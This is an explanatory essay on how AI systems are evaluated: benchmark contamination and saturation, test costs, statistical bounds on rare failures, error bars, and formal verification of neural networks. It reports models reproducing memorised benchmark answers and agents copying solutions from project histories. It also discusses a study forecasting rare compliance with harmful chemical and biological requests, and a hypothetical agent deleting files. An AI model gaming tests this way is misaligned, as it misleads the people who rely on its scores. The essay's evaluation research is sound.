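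OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each task. OpenAI reports that all three could reproduce some original repairs or descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5. The experiment proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

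The obvious remedy is to write new items and keep them private, as Epoch AI does with all but 12 FrontierMath problems. But a company that funds a benchmark may still see its private items. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see all but 50 of them, with solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

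That split allows a simple check, because a model that had learned the shared problems should do better on them than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for Tier 4, the hardest tier, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems (7 of 28) and 55% of the withheld ones (11 of 20). On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the withheld ones. So Epoch found no sign of a leak in Tier 4, but the tier has too few problems to rule out a small one.

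An agent can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Keeping the test problems out of the training data would not have prevented this copying.

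### How quickly tests wear out

Benchmarks used to take years to reach saturation, the point where they no longer distinguish between the best models. Pillay writes that programs needed five years to surpass people on the ImageNet challenge. Researchers introduced GLUE, a test of language understanding, in 2018 and considered it solved a year later. Its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted two years.

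FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist days. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a later run in which GPT-5 Pro reached 13%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

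Those scores are all for the original problems. On the corrected set of 43 problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98%. Days later, according to 量子位, the model solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

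Tier 4 therefore lasted about 14 months, but the scores between 5% and 98% aren't all comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. Even a mathematician who solved every problem correctly might have lost marks on the first version. The rise from 38% to 88% came partly from better models and partly from these corrections. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same model on both versions.

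The scores on ARC-AGI-3 need similar care because the software around the model changed. The best frontier model scored 0.5% around the time of the test's release in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the new model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects any model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI gave the second figure in its announcement and called the test saturated. That fairly describes what the whole system can do, but the right figure for a comparison with Opus 5 is 62.7%, and scores on the standard harness can still rise.

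METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably, even before they could solve everything in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The estimate requires some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until autumn 2026 took 16 hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, illustrates the resulting uncertainty with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has called estimates above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

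METR published an update to its task suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the old suite, and researchers should check that both suites give similar horizons for the same models before adding a horizon from the new suite to the old curve.

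Saturation is mostly not a problem for the pedestrian detector, because the carmaker's requirement is fixed and a detector that finds everyone in a sound test has met it. Saturation makes a test less useful for comparing models or finding the limit of what they can do, which is usually the purpose of testing general-purpose models.

### What new tests cost

Longer tasks cost more mainly because people have to attempt them. Take a set of 100 tasks of 16 hours each, with three paid attempts per task. That is

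$$100 \times 16 \times 3 = 4{,}800 \text{ hours},$$

or \$720,000 at \$150 an hour. The wage is the one METR assumed for skilled AI work in another project, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Actual testers may cost more or less.

This sum covers only the human attempts. People must also write the tasks, check the answers and replace any tasks that turn out to be broken. Apollo Research says that one good suite can take a small research team months, and that running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort.

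The price also rises as models improve. In METR's original plot, the length of the tasks that the best models complete doubles every four months. If that continues for a year, the tasks needed to find a model's limit will become eight times as long. On the same assumptions, a hundred tasks of 128 hours would cost \$5.76 million, and each attempt would take a programmer more than three working weeks. A tester could use fewer tasks or attempts, or estimate the times without paying anyone to try the tasks, but each of these makes the result less certain.

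Materials for computer security tests are also expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at \$50,000 to \$100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost \$1 million to \$2 million, and each would stop being a fair test once somebody published or repaired it.

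### Can machines write the tests?

Automatic generation could lower these costs, and already does for some kinds of task. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) starts with working code and uses software to introduce bugs that make existing tests fail. The working version serves as the answer, so nobody has to write one. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, chiefly for training models. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of recent GitHub repairs, with 1,319 tasks in the first release. Fresh tasks reduce contamination, since a model can't have trained on a repair made after its training ended. But they inherit any flaws in the projects' own tests, and SWE-bench Pro, which also collected its tasks automatically, shows how extensive those flaws can be.

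Machines have been more helpful for checking tests. OpenAI says its agents could inspect tests and attempted repairs at a depth that was previously too costly, and on SWE-bench Pro they were less likely than the engineers to call a task broken.

A mathematics test doesn't need an answer key if a program can check the proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems written in Lean, a language that allows this. All were unsolved when Epoch chose them, so there were no solutions to leak. An existing project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18 and warns that errors may remain. If a translation is wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement will still pass. By late October 2026, Epoch listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, which leaves fewer unsolved ones for testing later systems.

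These methods work where a program can decide whether an answer is right, so they don't cover the judgement needed to choose what to test. METR's November update included a trial of this judgement, in which models had to design new evaluations for AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

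## Deciding how many tests are enough

A detector that finds every pedestrian in 300 photographs may be excellent or just lucky. If it misses one pedestrian in 200 on average, it will still get through 300 photographs without a miss about 22% of the time. More tests make luck less plausible but never rule it out. A tester can, however, calculate how high the failure rate might still be after a given number of tests.

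### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the highest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

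When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a failure. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

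The carmaker's revised requirement allows the detector to miss no more than 1% of pedestrians in any one combination of lighting, weather and clothing. Each combination needs 300 photographs without a miss, so all 64 need 19,200. But a good detector will probably fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of pedestrians everywhere has only a 22% chance of getting through a single combination without a miss, and practically no chance of getting through all 64. The engineers can allow one miss per combination if they use about 470 photographs for each, but this raises the detector's chance of passing a single combination only to 32%. Passing good detectors reliably takes far more than the 300 photographs per combination given by the rule of three.

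Suppose a company wants its coding agent to delete a file outside the task no more than once in 10,000 tasks. Showing this takes 30,000 clean runs. If a person spends ten minutes reading the record of each run, the checking alone takes 5,000 hours. A program can spot deleted files much faster, but it can't spot every action a user would object to.

Another language model could read the records instead, but a judge that detects only half the failures doubles the bound to $6/n$. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is low enough.

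The count also starts again when the developer changes the system. If the agent deletes a file on run 20,000 and the developer repairs the fault, the 19,999 earlier clean runs don't count as tests of the repaired agent.

### Failures too rare to count

For failures that kill people, the required number of trials can exceed anything a developer could run. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $C$ is the confidence required and $R$ the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the number of miles without a death must be

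$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

This applies the rule of three, counting each mile as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years, even if nobody died. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

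Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends the conclusion but points out that the argument assumes neither the car nor the way it is used will change. No developer is likely to leave its software alone for 12.5 years. The argument also treats miles without an accident as the only evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may not be possible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road.

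Requirements for aircraft are stricter still. A commonly quoted one allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

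Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

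Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from earlier repairs. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required reliability. By this estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and at ten inputs a second the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

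Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side and calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer had no useful belief about its failure rate beforehand, then

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

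Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but we can be 95% sure of only about 53 more. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

Strong prior belief can make up for limited test evidence, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to end with an even chance of a million hours without failure must have believed nearly as much before the test started. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Any feasible test is unlikely to find a particular fault of that kind, yet a system with thousands of them would fail often.

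Engineers still use statistical testing. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends it while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. They can easily test for the detector's 1%, but they can't test enough to show that the coding agent destroys a customer's database less than once in a hundred million tasks. That claim would need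 other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the agent cannot reach the database.

### Error bars on a benchmark score

Most benchmark scores are nowhere near 100%, so the tester needs an interval around the score. If a model solves a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the usual formula for the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} ,$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, which gives an interval of plus or minus 3.5 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so its record of 80.9% carries about this much uncertainty even before anyone allows for the broken tasks.

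*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a fixed set of tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population of similar tasks, and the interval is for the score on that population. Some of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers, and the tester can reduce this part by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error). Unlimited repeats would cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller found that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, computes the basic standard error correctly.

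The formula fails when questions come in related groups. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller proposes using clustered standard errors, which account for these links. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger, so testers have to calculate the size of the effect rather than guess it.

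Video from the pedestrian detector's camera is an extreme case. At ten images a second, a person who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 images, and a detector that misses a dark coat in one image will probably miss it in the next. If all 50 images of each person give the same result, then 30,000 clean images amount to only 600 clean trials, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

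Comparing two models on the same tasks has an advantage. Both usually find the same tasks hard, so a tester can look only at where their results differ. Take two coding agents, A and B, on 500 tasks, with invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 360 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

Agent A scores 80% and agent B 76%. With only those scores, a tester gets an interval of −1 to 9 points for A's lead, so B could be the better agent. If the tester also has both agents' results on every task, a paired comparison cancels out the 440 tasks where they agree. The interval narrows to between 1 and 7 points, so A is probably better. Readers cannot make this comparison when developers publish only total scores.

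Even paired comparisons need many questions to detect small differences. Under assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a real difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions, nearly twice as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

Ranking many models creates another problem because the number of comparisons grows quickly. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six are equally good, and each comparison is independent and has a 5% risk of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is about 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. The paper applies it to six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims about which of two models is better hold up only when the analysis both pairs their scores by question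 and corrects for the number of comparisons.

Published error bars may be much too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the 80% score above, the corrected interval would be plus or minus 6 to 9 points.

### Small sets of long tasks

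The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Getting many results is hard when each task takes days and costs thousands of dollars. Suppose an agent completes four of five long tasks. The formula gives an interval from 45% to 115%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the agent completed all five, the formula would give an interval of zero width around 100%, wrongly implying that five tasks are enough to remove all uncertainty.

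Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated tests with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is easy to compute and better suited to small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. For four successes in five tasks, the methods give:

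| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 45% to 115% |
| Clopper-Pearson, designed never to be too narrow | 28% to 99% |
| Wilson | 38% to 96% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at the start | 36% to 96% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious for ordinary use, though a safety engineer may prefer caution. Their simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual formula. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, so the practical disagreement is about small tests. The choice of formula matters much less than the shortage of data, because all three valid intervals are consistent with both an agent that fails most of its long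 tasks and one that almost never fails.

In 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower. If horizons double every four months, the best models need almost 11 months to improve that much, so the interval is too wide to distinguish this model from one most of a year ahead or behind. METR's suite contained too few long tasks to produce a narrower interval. Running the same tasks more times would help only a little because, as Miller explains, it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

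### Whether the tests resemble use

All these calculations require a random sample of the cases that the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs, and say they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in 30,000 photographs, of which 300 show unlit roads. The supplier advertises a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. But for unlit roads alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of only 1 in 100. If a quarter of the pedestrians a car meets are on unlit roads, the overall miss rate could be about 1 in 400, or 25 times the advertised bound. The supplier's arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to the mix of roads in the photographs, 1% of which show unlit roads.

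Nobody knows the right mixture of tasks for testing the coding agent, because users invent new tasks and may give it harder ones once it has done well on easy ones. Running the same 300 tasks 100 times each yields 30,000 runs but only 300 separate situations. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. If one request in a million makes the agent leak a password, a random sample of 30,000 requests will very probably miss the problem, but an attacker needs to find only one such request.

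### Getting by with fewer trials

In simulation, a carmaker can drive 275 million miles far sooner than a hundred real cars could. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this change since their earlier paper, but they warned that the uncertainty shifts to whether the test software and the oracle are correct. If the simulator draws reflective strips as plain grey cloth, the detector may find every simulated road worker and still miss the real ones, and a billion more simulated miles will not reveal the error. Simulated miles support a claim about real roads only to the extent that somebody has checked the simulator against those roads.

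Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by concentrating them on dangerous cases and then correcting for having done so. If $f_i$ is 1 when test $i$ fails and 0 when it passes, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{probability of case } i \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of case } i \text{ in the test}} .$$

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 wears reflective strips on an unlit road, and the detector misses 20% of them and no one else. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 50,000. The tester devotes half of 10,000 trials to such pedestrians and records about 1,000 misses. Each miss gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $1{,}000 \times 0.0002/10{,}000 = 0.00002$, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, and random sampling would need more than 50 million pedestrians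 for the same precision.

The saving depends on the tester already knowing which cases are dangerous and how common they are. If reflective strips are five times as common on unlit roads as the tester assumed, the true miss rate is five times the estimate. A failure that nobody suspected gets no extra trials, so importance sampling is much better at measuring known weaknesses than at finding unknown ones.

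*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary test may still comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same request. The paper estimates the probability of compliance for each request, and looks at how the highest probability grows as the set of requests gets larger.

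They found that if the probability of compliance is written as $10^{-k}$, then $k$ for the riskiest request shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 typically has a probability of 1 in a million ($k=6$), and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 ($k=4$), the factor is two-thirds. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have $k \approx 2.7$, and the riskiest in 100,000 should have $k \approx 1.8$, or about 1 in 60. No request in the test set came close to working reliably, but the forecast is that a larger group of users would find one that does. The real method transforms the ten highest probabilities in the test set so that this pattern becomes straight, then fits a line to them.

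Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. When they forecast the risk in 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This accuracy could help a developer decide which weakness to investigate first, but because about a third of the forecasts were too low, it would not support a claim that the failure rate is below a stated limit.

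The forecasts also apply only if later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones in this experiment didn't learn from their failures. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model, which takes much less compute than collecting thousands of answers to each request. A coding agent can delete a database in many ways and after dozens of steps, so a tester would probably have to run every task thousands of times to measure a small probability, and would lose much of the saving in compute.

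## Proving properties of a model mathematically

However many inputs a tester tries, the others remain untried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. For a neural network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, the standard problem is to show that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

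A program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time, which leaves the question open.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

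The function $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many real networks consist mostly of sums and ReLUs. Suppose the requirement is that $y$ is at most 3.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value each node could take. Since $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2. Adding the two gives $y \le 4$, which is true but too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method adds the highest values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, although no input produces both. When $h_1$ is 2, both inputs are 1 and $h_2$ is 0.

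Splitting the problem into cases by whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative removes this slack, because the network is linear within each case.

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

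So $y$ never exceeds 2, and the requirement holds. But every extra ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Better bounds avoid some of the splitting. For $z$ between −2 and 2, $\max(0,z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+2)/2$. Using this line for both nodes gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 ,$$

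which proves the requirement without any cases. It works because the lines keep track of how each node depends on the inputs, so $x_2$ cancels. A stricter requirement, such as $y \le 2.5$, is also true but would still need the split. The best current verifiers combine the two ideas: they compute cheap bounds of this kind first and split only where the bounds fail.

### Aircraft that must not collide

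Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result, and a verifier can still be fast on many networks that people want to check.

The Reluplex verifier searches for a counterexample. It writes the network as a set of linear equations plus one condition per ReLU, starts from values that break some of these conditions, and repairs the broken conditions one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if five repairs haven't resolved it. Each split also tightens the bounds on other nodes, and splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

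Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, large enough to raise concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. The table could be replaced by 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Each has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice in situations between the ones they tried.

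Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A second property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four.

The counterexamples were at least as useful. One exposed a network that disagreed with the original table, a fault that the developers planned to fix by retraining. The requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice for a distant intruder failed on 35 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement.

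### How far verifiers have come

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The competition grew to 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks the next year, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

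| Network | Property | Time limit per problem | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | The ten requirements from 2017 | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 refuted, none left open |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still marks the same object after slight changes to the pixels | 5 minutes on average | 66 of 72 proved |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | The label survives slight changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 proved |
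| Two vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 proved |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives slight changes to the pixels | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 refuted, none proved |

ACAS Xu problems that took Reluplex hours in 2017 now often take under three seconds, though on faster hardware. The other rows show that a network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed the easy problems from it.

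The 94% success rate applies only to the competition's problems, not to networks in general. A benchmark needs votes from at least half the participants to enter the regular track, and nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without those, the winner's rate falls to 91%. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, and none of the competition's benchmarks involves proving anything about the text a language model generates.

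Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. In one competition benchmark, a network trained this way labels 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. When the allowed change rises to 8/255, a network trained for it labels only 57% correctly, and only 35% can be proved to stay correct.

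Verifiers can
 have bugs too. The organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner and 955 from a tool with a late programming error. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. It is unclear whether this result is a breakthrough or the product of a bug, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere and the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose an error. The organisers eventually want each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

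### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size, but its guarantees are probabilistic. Suppose a model has to decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian. The tester makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and takes the majority answer. A slight change to the original picture changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

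If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model answers "pedestrian" on a noisy copy with probability $p$ above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

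The tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce "pedestrian", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.997. With $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, $R$ is about 0.69. In a colour picture of 52 × 52 pixels, that covers a change of nearly 2/255 in every value at once. If 10,000 copies all produce "pedestrian", $R$ rises only to 0.86. The sample may have been lucky, in which case the true radius is smaller. If the estimate of $p$ is sound, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

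This guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model. A car that relied on it would have to run the detector 1,000 times on each image, which is 10,000 times a second at ten images a second. The detector must also work well on noisy images, or the vote will not produce a large majority.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer another probabilistic method, conformal prediction. NNV's developers use it for networks too large for their exact methods. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to set a range that should contain the output for a new input with a stated probability. This guarantee is weaker against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

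### What the proofs leave out

None of these methods can prove that a detector finds pedestrians. There is no mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so nobody can specify the set of all images that contain one. Testers instead take a hand-labelled photograph of a pedestrian and let $X$ be all the images that differ from it slightly. The proof then shows that the detector's answer is stable across $X$, but it doesn't cover a photograph of the same pedestrian turned sideways.

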